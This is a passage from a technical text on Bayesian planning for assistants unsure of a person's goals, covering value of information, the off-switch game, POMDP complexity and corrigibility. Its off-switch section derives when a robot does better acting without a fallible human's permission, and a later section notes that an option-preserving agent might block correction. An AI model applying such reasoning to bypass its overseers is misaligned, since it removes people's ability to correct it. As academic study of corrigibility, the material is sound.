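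This calculation is manageable because the second term needs only one ordinary plan for each utility function, made as if that function were known. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the same structure for an assistance game, with one uncertain step followed by a phase in which the robot knows the goal. This approximation is optimistic in general, but it is exact if the person and the robot can each work out independently which action goes with which goal, because the person's first action then reveals the goal.

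### Two questions for an owner who may be contrary

Asking a question usually reduces the agent's payoff, so the agent has to choose which questions to ask. Suppose the owner wants a dining table and is travelling. The agent thinks he is equally likely to want a plain or an ornate one. The right table is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and no table 0.

The owner is *reliable* with probability 0.8, in which case he answers any question correctly with probability 0.9. Otherwise he is *inverted* and answers correctly with probability 0.1. (These are the candid and contrary owners of the sofa example.) The assistant can send him up to two questions, each of which reduces utility by 1. It can ask which table he wants or ask a test question whose answer it already knows, such as which of two paintings he bought last spring. Given his type, his answers are independent.

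If the assistant asks about the table once, the answer is correct with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. Ordering the table he names is worth $10\times(0.74-0.26)=4.8$, or 3.8 after subtracting 1 for asking the question.

Asking the same question twice is worse. He names the right table both times with probability $0.8\times0.81+0.2\times0.01=0.65$ and the wrong one both times with probability 0.17. If his answers disagree, the assistant is back at even odds, and ordering a table is worth nothing on average. The total is again $10\times(0.65-0.17)=4.8$, and subtracting 2 for the two questions leaves 2.8. The second answer never leads to a better choice, because it either confirms the choice the assistant would have made anyway or leaves the assistant indifferent.

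Now suppose the assistant sends the test question first and then asks about the table. The belief table again has one row per hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives each new column.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Test answer correct | Then "plain" | Test answer wrong | Then "plain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants plain, reliable | 0.40 | 0.486 | 0.876 | 0.154 | 0.277 |
| Wants plain, inverted | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.069 |
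| Wants ornate, reliable | 0.40 | 0.486 | 0.097 | 0.154 | 0.031 |
| Wants ornate, inverted | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.346 | 0.623 |

The test answer changes how the assistant should interpret his next answer, but leaves the probability that he wants a plain table at one half. After a correct test answer, "plain" raises that probability to 0.88, and the assistant orders a plain table, which is worth 7.57. After a wrong test answer, "plain" lowers it to 0.35, and the assistant orders an ornate table, which is worth 3.08. The results are symmetric when he says "ornate".

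He answers the test question correctly with probability 0.74, so the pair of questions is worth $0.74\times7.57+0.26\times3.08=6.4$, or 4.4 after costs. Asking about the table first and testing him afterwards gives the same result. Every other policy is worth less. For instance, a policy of giving up after a wrong test answer, to save the cost of the second question, is worth 3.86.

Unlike comments on furniture, the test question can separate a candid owner who loves plain furniture from a contrary one who loves ornate furniture, because the assistant knows the right answer without knowing the owner's taste. This depends on the strong assumption that he is either candid in all his answers or contrary in all of them. If he might be candid about paintings and contrary about tables, with no connection between the two, the test would waste money.

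If the two types are instead equally likely, an answer about the table is correct with probability one half, so it is worth nothing by itself. The test answer alone is also worth nothing. But a correct test answer raises the probability that he is reliable to 0.9, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1. In both cases the assistant can then work out the right table with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The two answers together are therefore worth $10\times(0.82-0.18)=6.4$, the same as before.

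| Policy | Net value, types 0.8 and 0.2 | Net value, types 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order nothing and ask nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about the table once | 3.8 | −1 |
| Ask about the table twice | 2.8 | −2 |
| Ask one test question and one about the table | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Adding up the values of individual questions does not give the value of the set. When the types are equally likely, each question asked alone loses 1, so an agent that looks only one question ahead would ask none.

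*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) defines the value of information in a way that allows for this. It is the expected return of the Bayes-optimal policy from the present situation, given the full history, minus its expected return from the same situation with only its initial beliefs. Suppose the types are equally likely and the owner has answered the test question. With one question left, the assistant can expect a return of $6.4-1=5.4$. Without the test answer it could expect 0, so the answer is worth 5.4. If the assistant had no further question to ask, the same answer would be worth nothing.

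An owner known to be inverted is as useful as one known to be reliable, because the assistant can reverse his answers. In either case a single question is worth 8, or 7 after its cost. Under either prior, finding out the owner's type for certain would therefore be worth $7-4.4=2.6$. An owner known to answer at random is useless. His answers are correct half the time, like those of an owner whose two types are equally likely, but no test can make them informative.

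Under the optimal policy, the assistant still orders the wrong table with probability 0.18. With the original prior, if each question costs more than 1.6, the assistant should skip the test and ask about the table once, and if each costs more than 4.8, it should ask nothing. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a guaranteed meal, near a bush that has something better in one case out of ten. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily enough, its best policy is to eat where it is and never look at the bush. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain from it, so it may never learn the best behaviour.

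### Whether to act or let a person decide

Feedback can be a decision, as in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot has a plan whose utility $U$ it does not know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and let a person permit or stop it.

Suppose that $U$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 2. Acting at once is worth the mean, 0.5. A perfect judge permits the plan exactly when $U$ is positive, so deferring to that judge is worth

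$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]=\int_0^2\frac{u}{3}\,du=\frac{2}{3}\approx0.667.$$

The difference, 0.167, is the value of learning the sign of $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

Now let the judge err with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the plan is worth. An erring judge permits exactly the bad plans, which contributes $\int_{-1}^0 \frac{u}{3}\,du=-\frac16$. Deferring is worth

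$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac23-\varepsilon\,\frac16=\frac23-\frac56\,\varepsilon,$$

which falls to 0.5 at $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the judge errs more than 20% of the time, the robot should act without asking. The threshold is this low because the plan is good on average. Stopping every good plan would lose 2/3, whereas stopping every bad one saves only 1/6, so the judge has to be right at least four times as often as wrong.

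Whether the robot should defer depends on its uncertainty as well as the judge's skill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot were certain of $U$, deferring would be optimal only with a perfectly rational person. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

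If the robot does not know $\varepsilon$, only its mean matters for this single decision, because the value of deferring is linear in $\varepsilon$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) has a model of this kind, in which chance draws the plan's utility from a known distribution. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe the person in this model as rational with some fixed probability and otherwise choosing whatever minimises utility. They object, fairly, that such a person is unrealistic. For one decision, though, a person who is perverse with probability 0.2 is equivalent to an ordinary person who makes an unrelated mistake one time in five.

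The equivalence disappears as soon as the robot can learn about the judge. Suppose one judge is known to err 26% of the time, while another errs 10% of the time with probability 0.8 and 90% of the time with probability 0.2. The second judge's mean error rate is also 26%. Deferring to either is worth 0.45, so the robot should act alone, which is worth 0.5. Now suppose the robot can first ask one test question without losing any utility, and the judge errs on it at the same rate as on plans. Testing the first judge reveals nothing new, so the robot still gets 0.5. If the second judge passes, its mean error rate falls to about 12%, and deferring is worth 0.565. If it fails, the robot acts alone. With the test, the robot gets 0.548 on average from the second judge. A robot that deals with a judge repeatedly therefore needs the whole distribution of error rates, because it can find out which kind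 of judge it has.

The mean is also not enough when mistakes depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who permits a plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a noisier person. This person errs mostly on plans that hardly matter. If $U$ is spread evenly from −1 to 2, deferring stops being worthwhile when $\beta$ is about 0.8 and the person errs on about 28% of plans. The robot can tolerate more mistakes from this person than from one who errs without regard to the stakes.

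Benavoli and colleagues modify the game so that the robot first learns about the person's utility from the person's reported preferences. They prove that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that utility. A robot that settled on a single estimate would have no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

### Other problems with exact solutions

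A few larger families of problems also have exact solutions, each because some regularity keeps the calculation small.

**Conjugate priors.** A prior is *conjugate* to a kind of feedback if updating on that feedback changes the prior's parameters but not its mathematical form. Suppose the owner's reliability $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and has a beta prior, with density proportional to $r^{a-1}(1-r)^{b-1}$. After $m$ correct and $n$ wrong answers to test questions, the belief is again a beta distribution, with parameters $a+m$ and $b+n$. Its mean is $(a+m)/(a+b+m+n)$. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, the mean starts at 0.8 and is 0.75 after two correct answers and one wrong one. Ten test questions can produce 1,024 different histories but only 11 different final beliefs, so backward induction has few cases to evaluate.

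This simple update works only when the assistant knows the right answers. If it asks about the table, it cannot tell whether to add 1 to $a$ or to $b$. Its belief about $r$ becomes a weighted mixture of two beta distributions, one for each taste, and questions about other tastes add more distributions to the mixture. The calculation is still exact, but it is longer.

**Independent options.** Suppose an agent has to choose among options of unknown worth and can learn about an option only by trying it. If the options are independent, the agent can give each one a number that depends only on that option, called the *Gittins index*, and always take the option with the highest number. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equally good option whose worth is certain.

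They begin with a problem that the economist Weitzman solved, in which an agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one. An open box contains 10. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening either costs 1. The index of a closed box is the sure amount $g$ at which opening it would just cease to be worthwhile:

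$$\tfrac12(14-g_1)=1\;\Rightarrow\;g_1=12,\qquad \tfrac15(18-g_2)=1\;\Rightarrow\;g_2=13.$$

Both numbers exceed 10, so the agent should open a box, beginning with box 2. If box 2 is empty, the agent should open box 1 as well. This policy is worth 11.4. Opening box 1 first is worth 11.3, even though box 1 is the better choice for an agent that may open only one.

The index works because opening one box doesn't affect the other, and a closed box remains available. For the same reason, an index works for a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several gambling machines with unknown odds, provided that the machines are independent and the agent discounts future rewards geometrically. A machine's index is then the guaranteed payment per turn that the agent would find equally attractive. For a machine that pays 1 or 0, with a uniform prior over its success rate and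 a discount factor of 0.9, the index is about 0.70. This is higher than the agent's expected payment of 0.5 per turn because playing the machine also gives the agent information it may use in later turns.

An assistant that doubts its owner's reliability usually loses this independence. Each answer is evidence about the owner's type, which affects what all his other answers mean, including those about other pieces of furniture. In the two-question example, the test question has no value of its own for an index to measure. Scully and Terenin mention that Tor Lattimore, in lectures on a related method, called the setting where the Gittins index is optimal the "miraculous case". They argue that the index often does well outside this setting, but it no longer guarantees the best policy there.

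In a small POMDP, a policy for a fixed number of steps has a definite value under each hypothesis. Its value under a belief is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, so on a graph of value against belief, each policy is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two hypotheses. The best attainable value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. A finite problem has finitely many lines, so the graph of the optimal value is convex and made of straight pieces. One can then find the best policy for every belief at once.

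The two-question example needs four lines. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the owner is reliable.

| Policy | Value if reliable | Value if inverted | Value at belief $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order nothing and ask nothing | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| Ask about the table once and order what he says | 7 | −9 | $16p-9$ |
| Ask about the table once and order the opposite | −9 | 7 | $7-16p$ |
| Test him, then ask, and reverse his answer if he failed | 4.4 | 4.4 | $4.4$ |

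The line for testing is flat, which explains why both priors gave 4.4. It is the highest of the four for every $p$ between 0.1625 and 0.8375. If the assistant is more confident than that in either direction, it should skip the test. A prior of 0.8 falls just inside the range, so a slightly more trusting assistant would not have tested the owner.

Kaelbling and colleagues present an algorithm that solves POMDPs exactly, and in some cases they can reduce the solution to a controller with a small finite memory. They point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and one that drives on may learn from a crash that it was in a dead end. Likewise, the assistant tests its owner without being separately instructed to.

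### How quickly the small cases stop being small

These calculations show what the best policy does in a given problem, but they don't much help an agent find such a policy in a larger one. The table of beliefs for the two-question example has four rows. For an owner with forty independent yes-or-no tastes and the same two types, the table would need $2^{41}$ rows, about 2.2 trillion.

The assistant can avoid some of this growth if every question concerns a single taste. Given the owner's type, his answer about chairs then gives no information about his taste in lamps, so the assistant can store 40 probabilities for each of the two types and one more for the type itself, 81 numbers in all. But a remark about a whole room depends on many tastes at once, and after hearing one, the assistant can no longer represent its belief exactly with those 81 numbers. Even with a compact belief, it would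 still have to decide which questions to ask and in what order, and each answer could change the best next question.

According to *AssistanceZero*, the few earlier studies of assistance games had around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward function, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In the paper's own game, an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without having seen the design. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, too many for any computer to list individually.

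## Proofs that exact planning becomes intractable

The furnishing problem, with two actions and two possible comments at each of ten steps, has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies because each policy chooses between two actions at $1+2+4+\dots+512=1023$ points. There is one point at the start, two after the first comment, four after the second, and so on up to 512 before the last action. (The policy fixes its own earlier actions, so they add no further points.)

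Backward induction can choose the best action after each history separately, without listing these policies, because that action does not depend on what the agent would do after another history of the same length. The work therefore adds up across histories instead of multiplying as the number of policies does. But the method still visits every history, including those that follow poor actions. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations, there are $(AO)^T$ histories of length $T$, while the written description of the problem may barely grow as $T$ increases.

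Computer scientists compare problems to find out whether a cleverer method could avoid most of this work. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ.

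### Pleasing every possible owner

*Satisfiability* is a standard NP-hard problem. A formula has variables that can be true or false, and *clauses* such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", whose parts are called *literals*. A setting of the variables satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true. The formula is satisfiable if a single setting satisfies every clause.

The following derivation from standard results turns any formula into a planning problem with an unknown utility function. Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. At step $i$ the agent makes $x_i$ true or false. There are $m$ equally likely utility functions, and $u_j$ pays 1 if the final setting satisfies clause $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feedback is the same whatever the agent does and whichever utility function is true, so it carries no information. The highest expected utility is then

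$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[u_j\mid\pi]\;=\;\max_{x}\;\frac{\text{number of clauses that }x\text{ satisfies}}{m}.$$

Each utility function is easy to maximise on its own, because the agent only has to make one literal true. Their average reaches 1 only if a single setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Anyone who could find the Bayes-optimal policy in polynomial time could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, by following the policy and checking whether the resulting setting satisfies every clause, so finding the policy is NP-hard.

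Suppose an assistant decides in turn on curtains, a rug and a lamp for an owner who is away and cannot be reached. He has one of three equally likely utility functions. Under the first he wants at least one of the three items. Under the second he dislikes having both a rug and a lamp, unless there are curtains. Under the third he wants no curtains. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the three items, the formula is

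$$(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)\;\land\;(x_1\lor\neg x_2\lor\neg x_3)\;\land\;(\neg x_1).$$

| Arrangement | First function | Second function | Third function | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtains, with or without the other items | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| No curtains, neither rug nor lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No curtains, either a rug or a lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No curtains, both rug and lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

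Buying curtains first immediately satisfies two of the three possible utility functions but makes the third impossible to satisfy. The assistant can satisfy all three by leaving the curtains out, but it has to look ahead to see this. If two more functions were possible, one failed only by a rug alone and the other only by a lamp alone, every arrangement would fail exactly one of the five functions, and the best expected utility would be 4/5.

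The problem is hard because the variables have so many possible settings. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The list of hypotheses is short, and there is no Bayesian updating to do. Written as a POMDP, the problem has a hidden state that records only which clause counts, which step has been reached and whether the agent has already satisfied that clause. With 400 clauses, that makes about 81,000 states, few enough to store easily.

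Exact planning remains intractable even though the utility function is fixed from the outset and an agent that knew it would have an easy task. Allowing the feedback process to be unknown as well can't make the general problem easier, because a known process is the special case in which the prior gives one process probability 1. Better feedback would make planning easier. If the owner announced his utility function before the first purchase, the assistant would have only one clause to satisfy.

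### How close a fast method can come

An assistant might settle for slightly less than the best. Suppose every clause has exactly three literals, on three different variables. If the assistant sets each variable by tossing a coin, a given clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8. The assistant therefore earns 7/8 on average without planning. It can also guarantee 7/8 without coins if, for each value of the next variable, it calculates how many clauses it would satisfy on average by tossing coins for the remaining variables, and then chooses the value with the higher average.

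*On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) credits Håstad with the proof that 7/8 is the exact approximation threshold, even for satisfiable formulas. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* states that a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the optimum would imply P = NP. So in the assistant's problem, a fast planner can guarantee 0.875 when a perfect arrangement exists, but not 0.876 unless P = NP.

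This particular loss is tolerable, and it shrinks as clauses get longer. When every clause has $k$ literals, the threshold is $1-1/2^k$, which is already 99.9% for ten literals. Such utility functions are so easy to satisfy that an assistant choosing by coin toss would lose little.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves a much stronger result with a similar construction. In each round, chance draws one of the $m$ clauses, and the agent sets all the variables without observing anything. If the assignment satisfies the hidden clause, the next round begins with a new draw. The agent earns 1 if it passes all $m^2$ rounds and 0 otherwise.

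For a satisfiable formula, the agent can repeat a satisfying setting and earn 1 for certain. For any other formula, each setting fails at least one clause, so the agent passes a round with probability at most $1-1/m$ and passes them all with probability at most

$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

With ten clauses, 100 rounds reduce this to about 0.00003. An algorithm that always achieved even 1% of the optimum could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart. Lusena and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for an agent that observes nothing.

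This stronger result depends on the fresh draws. An agent with a single lasting utility function, out of $m$ that it can list, can guarantee only $1/m$ of the optimum this way, provided that no utility is negative and it can plan well for each hypothesis separately. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the utility it could attain if that hypothesis were known to be true, then pursues the hypothesis with the largest product. The optimum cannot exceed the sum of the $m$ products, so the largest product is at least $1/m$ of the optimum. This bound is useful when there are three hypotheses, but it weakens as $m$ grows and is almost useless at a million.

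### When chance sets some of the variables

So far the agent has had nothing to react to. Now suppose a fair coin sets every second variable, and the agent sees each result before it sets the next variable. The observations show the agent only how the coin landed, so they still carry no information about the utility function.

In the furnishing example, suppose a relative sends a rug with probability 1/2. The assistant decides on the curtains, sees whether a rug arrives, and then decides on the lamp. Its best policy is to leave out the curtains and buy a lamp exactly when no rug arrives, which earns 1. If it had to order the lamp before seeing whether a rug arrives, it could earn at most 5/6, because with no curtains, one of the two delivery outcomes would leave one case in three unsatisfied.

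The best expected utility is 1 only if the agent has a policy that satisfies every clause however the coins fall, because any failure would have positive probability and bring the average below 1. The agent's problem therefore includes deciding whether there is a value of $x_1$ such that, for each value of $x_2$, there is a value of $x_3$ such that, and so on, the whole formula is true. This decision problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in the class PSPACE and is as hard as any problem in that class.

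PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Backward induction needs only polynomial memory if the horizon is polynomially long, because the computer can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, storing only the current history and a few running totals for each of its steps. Checking every history still takes exponential time. PSPACE includes all of NP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but a proof that P and NP differ would also prove this.

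### The general theorems for a fixed number of steps

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the general results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). An agent that always sees the complete state can find the best policy in polynomial time, because it can work backwards over states and ignore how it reached them. If the agent sees only part of the state, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete.

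Lusena and colleagues ask whether some policy has an expected total reward above 0, where individual rewards may be positive or negative. They assume that the problem description lists every state, with tables of the probabilities and rewards for each action. They also assume that the horizon is no longer than the number of states, although any polynomial length would do.

| What the agent observes | What its action may depend on | Difficulty of the yes-or-no question | When a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum |
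|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | The state and the step | Polynomial time | Always: it can find the optimum itself |
| Nothing | The step | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| Part of the state | The latest observation | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
| Part of the state | The whole history | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |

The third row describes an agent without memory. Its policy is short enough to write down and easy to evaluate from the tables, but finding a good one is hard. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy. In the problem they construct, only optimal policies reach that average.

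The theorem in the last row concerns the value of the best policy, not the policy itself. A history-dependent policy usually has exponentially many entries, so no algorithm could print it in polynomial time. But an approximate value is a single number, and computing it is still PSPACE-hard.

A POMDP with few states cannot store the settings of all $n$ variables, so the agent has to restate them whenever a clause is checked. It could then cheat by calling a variable true for one clause and false for the next. To limit this, the hidden state stores the setting of one randomly chosen variable, and an answer that contradicts it excludes the agent from all later rounds. Lusena and colleagues show that cheating can add at most $2n$ to the total reward, however many rounds there are. The total reward for honest success grows with every round, so with enough rounds it far exceeds what cheating can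 add.

The description of a planning problem can also be much shorter than its list of states. A house with 40 yes-or-no features has $2^{40}$ possible states, but a designer may be able to describe the effect of each action feature by feature. For problems stated in this compact form, Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed amount of the best policy, even if the agent sees the whole state. The result is unconditional because it relies on the proven fact that EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is larger than P. Their examples include rewards too large to write out in full, so the theorem does not settle whether the same limit holds when rewards are moderate.

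### Planning without a last step

Without a fixed horizon, some planning problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove that it is *undecidable* whether an agent has a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. They prove the same for infinite-horizon POMDPs in which the agent's objective is average reward, total reward or discounted total reward.

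The proof starts from an older result about *probabilistic automata*. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string, of any length, brings the automaton to a goal state with high enough probability. An agent that observes nothing faces the same problem, because choosing a sequence of actions is like choosing a string. A computer can test strings one after another and may find a good one, but until it does, it can't tell in general whether one exists.

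Some of these problems cannot even be approximated. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) reports that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching a goal in a POMDP. However long a plan is, a longer one may do much better.

Discounting removes this obstacle. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and each step multiplies their weight by $\gamma$, then everything after the first $T$ steps is worth at most

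$$\gamma^T\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses this bound to replace an infinite-horizon problem with a finite-horizon one. The fraction on the right is the largest total the agent could earn, so the error is at most $\gamma^T$ times that total. The same bound holds for an unknown utility function if every candidate is a discounted sum of amounts between 0 and $r_{\max}$.

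For discounted totals with bounded rewards, truncating the sum approximates the optimal value to any desired accuracy, so Madani and colleagues can't be right that their undecidability results extend to the corresponding approximation problems in this case. The exact question remains undecidable. Suppose someone asks whether the best policy earns more than 50. A computer can calculate the value to within 1, then to within 0.1, and so on. If the value is 50.03 or 49.98, the computer can eventually answer. If the value is exactly 50, the range will keep shrinking around 50 and the computer will never be able to stop.

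Truncation makes the problem finite, but it may still be enormous. The following table shows how many steps an agent has to consider to keep the error within 1% of the maximum total, and how many histories of that length there are with two actions and two observations.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps needed | Histories of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | about $10^{26}$ |
| 0.99 | 459 | about $10^{276}$ |
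| 0.999 | 4,603 | about $10^{2771}$ |

Greater accuracy adds fairly few steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the error to 0.1% takes 688 steps, about 50% more than keeping it to 1%. But each extra step multiplies the number of histories by four. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 adds more steps than improving accuracy does, because an agent that gives nearly full weight to the distant future has to plan much further ahead.

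### Updating the belief can be as hard as planning

In the clause problem, the agent could easily compute its belief because it could list all the hypotheses. Inference becomes a separate source of hardness when hypotheses are combinations of many features, like the owner's forty tastes in the previous section.

The following small derivation shows the effect of unknown reliability. Suppose the owner has $n$ independent tastes, each of which is equally likely to be a yes or a no, and that he is equally likely to be careful or careless. The assistant shows him a finished house. A careful owner calls it perfect exactly when his tastes satisfy every clause of a certain formula. A careless owner calls it perfect with probability $2^{-2n}$, whatever his tastes. If $s$ is the fraction of all combinations of tastes that satisfy the formula, and the owner says "perfect", then

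$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{"perfect"})=\frac{s}{s+2^{-2n}}.$$

If no combination satisfies the formula, $s$ is 0 and the owner must be careless. If at least one does, $s$ is at least $2^{-n}$, and the probability that he is careful is at least $1/(1+2^{-n})$, which is more than 0.999999 with 20 tastes. So an assistant that could estimate this probability to within 0.4 could decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Working out whether to trust the owner is therefore NP-hard, even when the assistant has heard only one remark and has no purchases left to plan.

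Simulation does not avoid the problem. The assistant could draw imaginary owners at random and keep only those who would have called the house perfect, but if only one combination out of $2^{40}$ fits, it may have to draw trillions of owners before it keeps one.

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that describe a large probability distribution by showing which quantities depend directly on which others. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in these networks is also NP-hard.

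Evaluating a given policy can also be hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions. Calculating the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that contains questions about whether more than half of a huge set of cases have some property. Finding the best small policy is even harder, because it requires searching through policies and evaluating each one.

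### Priors over every computable environment

Instead of choosing a short list of hypotheses, an agent could give positive probability to every computable environment, as AIXI does, but then no computer can find the optimal policy.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that AIXI is not *limit computable*, which is a weaker requirement than being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program eventually settles on the right answer, even if it revises its output many times first and never indicates that it has settled. However, for any positive $\varepsilon$, there is a limit computable agent whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's.

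Near-ties between actions help explain the difference. If two actions have exactly the same value, successive estimates may put first one ahead and then the other, so the program never settles on either. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best can stop comparing once its estimates are accurate enough.

This helps little in practice, because the agent has to act now and cannot know whether the program's current answer is its final one. A designer who wants a usable calculation has to replace the universal prior with a smaller set of hypotheses, and then faces the finite problems above.

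### When the truth arrives later

Uncertainty about utility is easy to plan for in the *delayed specification* games of *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In these games, as in the dining-room example, the agent learns the whole reward function at some later time. The agent always sees the whole physical situation, and reward depends only on the current state. The person's announcement of the reward function does not affect the world, and the agent's actions do not affect when it comes.

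As before, the agent balances average reward now against what it will be able to achieve later. Only what it can achieve later matters if all states have the same average reward, and only average reward matters if all states leave it equally able to achieve the possible goals.

Suppose now that the announcement comes with the same probability $p$ at every step. The paper proves that the agent can act as if it were in an ordinary, fully observed decision process, with reward

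$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V_\theta(s)\big]$$

and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average reward function and $V_\theta(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from state $s$ once $\theta$ is known. At each step, the truth arrives with probability $p$ and the agent can expect the average of $V_\theta(s)$ from then on. Otherwise it collects the average reward and faces the same choice again. Nothing needs remembering, because an agent that has heard nothing so far is no closer to hearing something.

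For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an owner is equally likely to prefer blue or ochre. His favourite colour is worth 3 a step and the other one −3. The assistant can leave the room bare, worth 0 a step, or paint it grey, worth 1 a step under either taste. Paint is permanent. If the room is still bare when the owner states his taste, the assistant can paint it the right colour and earn 3 a step from the next step onwards, which is worth 27. A grey room is worth 10 from any point. The new reward is therefore $27p$ for the bare room and $(1-p)+10p=1+9p$ for the grey one. These are equal at $p=1/18$, so the assistant should wait if the owner will take fewer than 18 steps on average to state his taste, and otherwise paint the room grey.

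This calculation requires computing one ordinary plan for each possible reward function and one more for $R'$. For short lists of reward functions and states, it takes polynomial time, whereas POMDPs in general are PSPACE-hard. The calculation does not make the clause problem easier. For the reward in that problem to depend only on the current state, the state would have to record every variable the agent has set, and there would be $2^n$ states to list.

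The simplification also depends on the agent being unable to hurry, delay or block the announcement. The paper points out that an agent that shares an environment with people and tries to keep its options open might prevent them from correcting it. The model excludes this possibility, so the theorem does not guarantee that such an agent would allow correction.

### What the worst case leaves open

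All these theorems concern families of problems. If a family is NP-hard, any fast algorithm must fail on some of its members, unless P = NP, but it may still do well on every member that comes up in practice. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal for many POMDPs, and that the theorems only rule out a guarantee for every case. A single problem of fixed size is never hard in this sense. In the two-question example of the previous section, four lines on a graph were enough for an exact solution.

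Hard formulas link their variables in complicated ways, but an owner's tastes may be simpler. Suppose every candidate utility function adds up separate amounts for the rug, the lamp and the curtains. The average over candidates has the same form, so if no feedback is coming, the assistant can decide on each item separately, with $n$ small calculations instead of a search through $2^n$ arrangements. If each room has to match only the room next to it, the assistant can still plan exactly by working along the corridor and storing the best total so far for each way of furnishing the latest room.

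Similar regularities help when the agent gets observations. Lusena and colleagues cite a theorem of Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko about agents trying to reach a goal. If each observation is compatible with at most a fixed number of states, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy whose probability of success is within a chosen constant of the optimum. Lusena and colleagues also mention a well-known maze in which an agent needs to remember only one bit of its past to act optimally.

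Whether real assistance problems have enough structure of this kind is an empirical question that the theorems can't settle. The theorems also assume a fixed feedback process, and planning jointly with a person who adapts to the agent can be harder still. Lusena and colleagues suggest that testing an approximate algorithm on examples may be the best way to find out in reasonable time how good it is.

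## When the person adapts to the agent

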